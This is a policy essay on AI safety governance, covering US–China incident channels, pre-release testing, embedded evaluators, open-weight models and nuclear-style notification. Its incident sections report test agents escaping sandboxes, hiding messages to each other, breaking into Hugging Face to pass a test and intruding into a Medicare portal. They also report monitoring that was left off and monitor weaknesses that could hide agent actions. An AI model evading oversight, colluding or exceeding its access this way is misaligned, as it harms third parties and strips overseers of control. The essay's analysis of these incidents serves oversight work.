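Six of the nine documents are bills from American states. California, New York and Illinois have each approved one, California's governor vetoed another, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have not passed. The other three documents are the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The list includes no Chinese rule, and the researchers say that voices from developing countries are missing.

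The documents also share authors and advisers. CSIS explains that the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in several of the processes. Bengio supported the failed Californian bill and then led work on risk reduction for the EU code. This overlap makes it easier to write compatible rules, but it also means that the nine texts are not independent judgements that the measures work.

The duties differ more than the wording suggests. Only some of the nine documents require a company to have an outsider conduct or check its risk assessment. Illinois requires this, while California and New York removed stronger provisions during the legislative process and now ask companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. A developer could therefore comply in California and New York with a risk assessment that would not satisfy Illinois.

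*The Essential Convergence*, a study of eight jurisdictions by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The group launched the report alongside the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, a note by ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, the researchers studied what governments were already doing rather than what they ought to do. They searched laws, regulations and policy frameworks for common safeguards, such as evaluation before deployment and protection of model weights.

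Unlike CSIS's method, this one includes China, but it combines very different kinds of evidence. In GCSP's account of the report, South Korea and Brazil have passed laws, India and the EU have issued guidance, and the US Congress is still debating. The evidence for agreement on testing includes one framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia and another from the Emirati company G42, none of which can bind its government.

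| Question | Common wording | Actual duty |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers look for severe risks? | Yes, in most major jurisdictions | Legal duty in the EU and South Korea, mostly about content in China, state laws only in the US |
| Must an outsider test the model? | Widely recommended | Illinois and, with exceptions, signatories of the EU code |
| Must a dangerous model stay unreleased? | In the Seoul commitments and many company frameworks | Case by case, through Chinese approval, EU enforcement or US export controls |

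The proposed compact has some advantages as a starting point for negotiation. It needs no world regulator, and it would apply only to extreme risks. The authors also point out that countries without frontier developers control markets, public purchasing, energy and investment, and they call using this influence "demand-side governance". A group of African governments could, for example, refuse to buy a model for their health services until its developer shared certain test results with them.

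The list of risks isn't settled. ICT4Peace describes safeguards against two ultimate dangers, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. GCSP refers to four, including cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The shorter list would be much easier to agree on, because an official in Beijing and a judge in Washington would rarely agree on which speech counts as manipulation.

The suggested threshold would also make agreement harder. The compact would apply to models that were trained with at least roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. CSIS cites estimates that no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by May 2026. The United States is unlikely to accept a rule that covers its own companies and appears to exempt China's, so negotiators would need a test of capability that doesn't depend on computing power alone.

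### An exchange of testing practices

The United States and China have agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI. In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use it to exchange ["best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release"](#), according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

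An exchange of practices would commit countries to less than a common duty would. American and Chinese officials could tell each other how many attempts they make on a hacking test without either country promising to test any models. This would still be useful, because if one side reported 300 attempts and the other 30,000, each would understand the other's safety claims much better.

The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, has spoken of the need to "check brakes before setting off". His remark suggests that Beijing may also want to discuss action before release, but the official Chinese announcement of the talks did not describe their scope.

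In a Caixin column of 24 November, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, welcomed the two governments' plan to warn each other about incidents but pointed out that such warnings come after something has gone wrong. He argued that the logical next subject for the governments to discuss is what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system.

There is a good case for putting pre-release measures first. Governments can limit the damage from a dangerous model by warning each other, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. China already reviews some services before launch and the United States tests some models, so both governments have something to build on.

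Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a smaller step, which a researcher who wants quick results might prefer. Technical experts from the main agencies would meet regularly, without bargaining over concessions. A demand for binding duties could end these meetings before the experts agree on what their tests measure. Abiri's proposal is compatible with this one if the experts meet first and the duties come later.

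Neither government is well organised for even the smaller step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither has yet brought together the ability to test models, authority over national security, and diplomatic coordination. In China, according to Delo, many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that can't require companies to show them their most advanced models. The people who understand the tests may therefore attend the talks without being able to promise anything.

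### Speed and cost

The main American objection is that requirements before release would slow the United States while China catches up. In 2025 submissions to the US government, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of global competition in AI. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

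Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even by its own standard. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He argues that if a rival catches up that quickly, a little extra speed gives no lasting lead, while the dangerous abilities spread to everyone.

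This argument is persuasive about the long run but less so about a single release. A 30-day delay would use up about a twelfth of a 12-month American lead over a rival, but about a third of a three-month lead. A government that values its lead will therefore resent the delay more when the lead is shorter. The underlying disagreement between Abiri and his opponents is about whether a three-month lead is worth having.

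The objection is much weaker if both countries accept the duty. If American and Chinese developers each waited 30 days, the gap between them would stay about the same. A review also needn't add 30 days to the schedule, because government testers can work while the company runs its own tests. Each side would still find it hard to be confident that the other was waiting too, especially since a company can use a model internally without announcing it.

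Abiri bases his argument about cost partly on environmental regulation. He cites a review of the evidence that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and he claims that pollution standards created the carmakers Tesla and BYD, though subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped those companies. The review is relevant, but factories usually have years to adapt to a new emissions limit, whereas AI developers compete over releases a few weeks apart. His evidence shows that regulation needn't ruin an industry, but not how much a particular AI test would cost.

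Judging by their behaviour, developers seem willing to have their models tested as long as the tests are optional and they still decide whether to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, Fortune reports, although it invites the government to examine their best models. But New York and California both dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their laws, New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. CSIS attributes the failure of rules against releasing high-risk models to industry opposition and a fear of excessive burdens.

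Small companies complain instead that an outside evaluation costs them a much larger share of their budget, though high thresholds protect most of them. CSIS is more worried about independent evaluators, because the Illinois law and the Michigan bill put duties on them as well as on developers. Small research groups, which are already few, might stop offering evaluations if they could be penalized for a mistake.

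An agreement could leave the release decision to each country, which would avoid the most contested point. Both governments would require their developers to test for the same two dangers, that a model could help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers would also have to report the number of attempts and what they did when a result was unclear. The United States would have to make part of a voluntary scheme mandatory, which its current government has refused to do. China would have to add these tests to a review designed mainly to check content, but it already has the legal framework.

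## Risks that arise before release or after open publication

A duty that begins on a model's release date does not cover harm the model causes earlier, inside the company building it. The duty may also protect people only briefly if someone else publishes an equally capable open-weight model a few months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They got around both restrictions and, without being told to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test.

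OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. Agents running on it left messages for each other in a shared software store. The first message appeared on 12 May, during training, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access.

The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the store, which happened to delete the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

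Three outside researchers also investigated, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, so the explanation of why the safeguards failed comes only from OpenAI.

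The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

Developers have to weaken some safeguards in such tests, but OpenAI had also not been running its usual monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made it. A developer can switch off a model's refusals and leave the monitor on, and a rule could easily require that.

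### Which rules covered the research model?

Most release-based rules barely applied to this model because it had no release date. China's rules cover services offered to the public, and the American order of June 2026 is voluntary. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the European market, so it is doubtful that they cover a model the company keeps internal.

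California's SB 53 comes closest because it also covers internal use, though it is unclear whether a test run counts as use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally. It extends them to internal models only "in some cases", when the danger is that a model gets around human oversight, which was the danger involved in the July incident.

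California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, broad claims that it could bring against many kinds of business. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Even if California wins, the lawsuit was filed after the damage had occurred.

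### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants American legislation to include embedded evaluators.

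Anthropic gave six METR researchers internal access in October. They have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish. It can make them remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but they may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

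Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's position, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in September to adopt the same idea, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out. The terms are much narrower than Anthropic's:

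| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can question |
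| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators see. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Both criticisms seem fair. The other signatories of the White House accord have promised an outside auditor, a weaker commitment than a permanent team.

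A pilot from 21 July to 11 August offers some evidence that close access works. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, studied OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

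It is harder to say whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the July break-in. An OpenAI team had already seen the warning signs in May, so other observers would have helped only if they recognised the signs' importance or were free to report them to someone else. Evaluators can also be overwhelmed by the amount of material. Mother Jones notes that the investigators had so much that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

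In China, no outside evaluator has a right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, so their powers do extend to training. China's Framework 3.0 also includes safety checks during training, but only as guidance for developers.

Companies already worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor, and governments would worry far more about evaluators from a rival country. A more realistic agreement would let each country choose its own evaluators and require them all to answer the same questions. The first question could be whether the company monitors its internal tests as closely as its public products. Amodei's proposal is a difficult starting point for talks with Beijing because he pairs it with limits on China's access to chips. Zhao expects Beijing to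 judge such a package by its effect on competition as well as on safety.

### How much time a safeguard buys

A company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model once other people have copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but copies still circulate widely.

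Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. They can delete a separate filter, and they can undo the model's refusal training with a little more training on examples of compliance. Transformer calls this trivial with current techniques. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to reverse, but a determined user may be able to put the knowledge back.

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. That range is wide, and a model's lag can vary greatly between skills. The lag in dangerous skills is what matters for safety, and it may differ from the average.

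Suppose a closed model learns to find serious flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need six months to fix them. If an open model catches up after 12 months, the hospitals have six months to spare. If it catches up after three months, attackers have three months to exploit flaws that the hospitals haven't yet fixed. The safeguards on the closed model are worthwhile in both cases, but only if the hospitals use the time before the open model catches up to fix the flaws.

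Delaying a closed model's release can give defenders more time before an open model catches up. If the developer holds the model for four months and an open model catches up three months after release, defenders have up to seven months. The extra four months help only if someone tells defenders about the flaws or gives them early access to the model, as Anthropic did for its partners with Mythos. Delay also keeps a powerful model unreleased for longer, and release-based rules are weakest during that period. Governments that ask developers to wait should therefore also ask how they will contain the model in the meantime.

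### The dispute over open models

Supporters of open models point out that anyone can run one without a foreign company's permission, keep the data at home and adapt the model to a local language. The American directive of June 2026, which cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, gave other countries a strong reason to want this independence. Open weights also let university researchers study how a model works internally and give small companies an alternative to a few large suppliers. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent.

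Opponents of open publication reply that a mistake is permanent. Transformer criticised DeepSeek for publishing its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some privately, and Transformer thought that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It worried that a later model would be dangerous and that nobody would find out until it was too late.

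So far the benefits of open models are easier to document than severe harm from them. Transformer found few concrete cases in which DeepSeek's models had caused serious damage, though some cyberattacks had been reported. This is a good reason not to restrict today's ordinary open models, but it does little to justify publishing one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the limited harm from weaker models is weak evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

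China benefits from open models, which have become one of its main contributions to AI in other countries. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, its planning agency issued an action plan for AI cooperation that covers both "open ecosystems" and security. China's rules have a gap for open models because, as Zhao explained, publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public.

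The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models too, partly so that the world would build on American ones. The EU exempts many open models from some of the AI Act's documentation requirements, but not those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developing countries don't have a single position. Many emphasise capacity-building, which gives them a reason to favour models they can download, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in Geneva for guaranteed access on their behalf. The UN panel cautions that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence AI development as well as unequal access, so free weights would solve only part of their problem.

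### Staged release and shared tests

All of these positions are compatible with a delay before publication. In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service, then gives the weights to selected researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019.

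Hosting a model before publishing it can show the developer how people misuse it while it can still be withdrawn, but not what they will do once they can retrain it. Testers therefore have to try this themselves before publication, by removing the safeguards from a copy and training it to be as dangerous as they can make it. If the altered copy still can't help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, the developer has much better evidence of safety than a list of refused requests.

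Developers also need to decide what to compare the result with. A company may argue that its model adds little to what is already available. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 50 on some scale of danger, and each new model is allowed to score up to 3 points more than the last. After five releases the score could reach 65, although no single release made much difference. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the fourth release, at 62. Governments would have to agree on such a limit, because a company that respected it alone would simply lose users to one that didn't.

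Shared tests are easier to arrange for open models than for closed ones. A developer that plans to publish its weights in a month gives up little by giving them to a tester now, provided the tester doesn't leak them. The tester's questions are more sensitive than the weights, especially questions about weapons or hacking. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with AVERI, an institute that develops AI audits, in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. An American institute could use similar technology to test a Chinese model without revealing its questions, and a Chinese institute could test an American model the same way.

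There is some Chinese interest in this kind of work. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and capacity for evaluating models. This is only an invitation and doesn't specifically cover dangerous abilities, but Western institutes could respond by proposing a few tests for open models.

A 30-day wait would hurt an open-weight developer less than it would hurt a company at the frontier, because the open-weight developer's model is already months behind. A model that fails safety testing would be harder to deal with. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other veto a release, so each would need its own authority to stop one. China could extend its existing approval system to published weights, but the United States would probably need a new law.

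## Warning other governments of serious AI incidents

Incident notification means one government warning another about a serious event caused by or involving AI. A government can't supervise a foreign developer's tests, but it can ask to be warned promptly when something goes wrong.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers of a Chinese hospital. A useful warning takes five steps:

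1. The company notices. If it doesn't, the first sign of trouble is a hospital whose systems fail for no obvious reason.
2. The company tells an authority at home. Otherwise it may quietly fix the fault, and Washington first hears of it from Beijing.
3. The government judges the report against a threshold. Without one, officials may pass on every minor fault until the other side stops reading, or hold everything back while they argue.
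4. A known contact tells a known contact abroad. If nobody has this job, the warning can sit in an embassy over a weekend.
5. Both sides respond. The company stops the agent and explains how it got in, and the hospital closes the gap. If nobody acts, the warning has only caused alarm.

If each of the five steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A perfect telephone line between the two capitals would raise that to just 66 per cent, because it would improve only the fourth step.

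The last step also depends on the tools available to the victim. In July, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked its staff, who used an open Chinese model instead. The company's head told the UN Security Council about this in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

### The Medicare portal

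On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

Depending on the day of discovery, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. A fixed deadline that ran from discovery would have changed only the second part:

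| Deadline after discovery | If OpenAI found out on 1 August | If it found out on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Notice by 4 August, 37 days sooner | Notice by 3 September, 7 days sooner |
| 5 days | Notice by 6 August, 35 days sooner | Notice by 5 September, 5 days sooner |
| 15 days | Notice by 16 August, 25 days sooner | Notice by 15 September, 5 days later than the real one |

A 15-day limit might therefore have made no difference. Even the 72-hour limit would have left Australia uninformed for at least 47 days, because most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew. To shorten that part of the delay, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the logs. A deadline on its own could slightly discourage companies from looking for incidents, since it starts to run only once they find one.

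"Discovery" needs a definition too. An engineer may see a strange log entry weeks before the company's lawyers agree that there was an intrusion. A safer rule would start the reporting period at reasonable suspicion and let the company correct its first report later.

### Reporting rules at home

Several governments already have reporting duties that could supply the second step, though they differ in what they cover.

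| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State emergency office, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | State office |
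| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Serious network incidents, whatever the cause | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators, and in some cases the police |

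The Medicare intrusion shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. If nobody was hurt, California's law would probably cover it only under the clause on deception, which requires that the model's behaviour materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The European code fits the case better because it has a category for cyber breaches. China's measures set by far the shortest deadlines, but they deal mainly with the network that suffers an incident, so they don't clearly require a developer to report that its own agent broke into someone else's network.

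None of these rules would have required a report to Australia. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, which could then warn another country, but the law doesn't require either step.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers definitions that governments could share. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The Medicare intrusion would be an incident if it broke privacy law, and a hazard if it didn't. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, were a hazard.

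Warnings about hazards give other countries the most time to prepare, but governments have the least reason to issue them because nobody abroad has noticed anything. A first agreement would work better if it required governments to report incidents and invited them to report hazards. China isn't an OECD member, but it could use the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards without adopting the organisation's whole system.

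### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in New York and Washington. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, as the leads for the AI dialogue.

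After the leaders met in Washington that week, both governments published similar results. China's foreign ministry said they would set up ["a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"](#) and hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing kept its own wording but said it respected the American one.

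The two sides may differ in substance as well as wording. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which would help ["prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems"](#), as The Straits Times quoted him. China's phrase is a weaker commitment, because a communication channel can exist without a duty to use it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the result so far as an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism.

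Trump and Xi added very little detail when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and thin evidence for the exact phrase, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* gives a similar account. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, yet he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

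Bessent claimed a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In Xinhua's account, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi spoke of human control in general. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The agreement Bessent described covers more decisions, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

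It is also unclear whether the planned November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese daily United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. Abiri's Caixin column, published five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, also described the round as still to come, so the leaders' meeting was evidently separate from it.

Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Reports from Shenzhen mention no AI agenda for it. The most useful outcome would be a modest one, naming the people who will answer the channel and setting a date for it to open.

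This may not happen quickly. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing sees infighting in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to. The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trade negotiators lead the AI dialogue, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. An incident channel has to work when relations are at their worst, so it would be safer to keep it separate from talks that either side might break off.

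### Definitions, staff and secrets

Experts would set very different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

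Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If a criminal in a third country used an American model to attack a Chinese bank, the American government might not know about it, while the model's developer might have the most useful records. The two governments would also have to decide whether the channel covers any harm done with a country's models or only harm done by its developers.

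EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo thinks it needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes, while Sisson wants incidents involving nuclear command systems to reach the leaders quickly. Both could be satisfied if technicians receive alerts first and can contact the leaders directly. The two countries are also working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials would need to connect the two systems, because an AI agent that accidentally enters a military network could be mistaken for an attack.

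Sensitive information is the hardest of the three. To convince Beijing that the hospital break-in was an accident, Washington might have to explain what the agent was supposed to do and which software flaw it used. The same flaw may still be open in thousands of American systems. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such details. A first message could omit most of them and give only the time, the systems affected, whether the activity was continuing, and how to stop it.

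### The nuclear precedent

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident shows how warnings between governments can work. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force in October. More than 120 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

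Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify other countries if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. It must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

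The convention also lists what the warning should contain, as far as the state knows it: the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, and any protective measures. The list does not include the reactor's design, and a state may mark information as confidential. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA must keep one too. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary, but all five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they would do so.

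Governments have a mixed record of warning each other about nuclear accidents. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan reported regularly to the IAEA, but South Korea complained that it had no advance warning when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no government reported a release. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels were too low to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so a government could also have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident didn't apply.

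The convention therefore didn't stop governments from staying silent about accidents, but it gave them an agreed notification form, permanent contacts and regular exercises. Governments could copy all three for AI incidents without settling their larger disputes. They couldn't copy the detection of fallout, which reveals an accident even if the responsible government denies it. The victim of an AI intrusion may find only an unknown user in its logs.

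Governments also have no equivalent of the IAEA to pass on warnings. Linking all 193 UN members directly to one another would take 18,528 lines, compared with 193 lines to a central office. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global alert system, to follow a few simple agreements and ways of verifying them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting. China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while the United States rejects global control. Both might still accept a voluntary mailbox that only forwards warnings, since it would not control anything.

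### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports an incident admits a failure and may reveal what its companies can do. If it stays silent, the other side may find out and suspect an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting does the government 10 units of harm and that being found out does 50. It does better to report when the chance of discovery is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. Governments will therefore probably report intrusions into foreign systems, which the other side is more likely to discover, more readily than dangerous events inside their own laboratories.

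Governments have more reason to stay silent if recipients misuse their reports. If the recipient used each warning for propaganda or to justify new trade restrictions, the harm a government suffers from reporting might rise from 10 to 25, and it would stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 50 per cent. This worry is realistic. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent also cited "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. According to Roytburg, Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

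The two governments could agree not to publish each other's reports or cite them in trade disputes. Neither could enforce this, but each would know that if it broke the agreement, it might stop receiving warnings.

A dishonest government could also attack a rival's network and then use the channel to claim that an AI agent had escaped. Honest governments face a related problem, which Christopher LaRoche raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. As The Straits Times reports, he wrote that it is unclear how either country would assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Prompt help is better evidence than a denial, because an attacker who stopped the agent at once and gave the victim enough detail to close the security gap would lose most of what the attack had gained. The attacker could still keep any data already copied, so the victim would have good reason to check its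 own records before accepting the explanation.

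## How compliance could be checked

A government usually can't check for itself whether a foreign developer is keeping an agreement, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Washington and Beijing have planned a dialogue and an incident channel, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither comes with any means of verification.

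### Labels, documents and spending

Labels on public products are the easiest measure to check. A tester can open an ordinary account, generate some images and run them through a detector, or phone a bank and note whether the voice identifies itself as an AI. Regulators, journalists and competitors can do this today. If 5 per cent of a product's images lacked the required mark, someone who generated 60 images would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unmarked image.

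A company could cheat by recognising the tester. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Testers can make this harder by using many ordinary accounts, and by using them in several countries, since a company may mark its output only where the law requires it.

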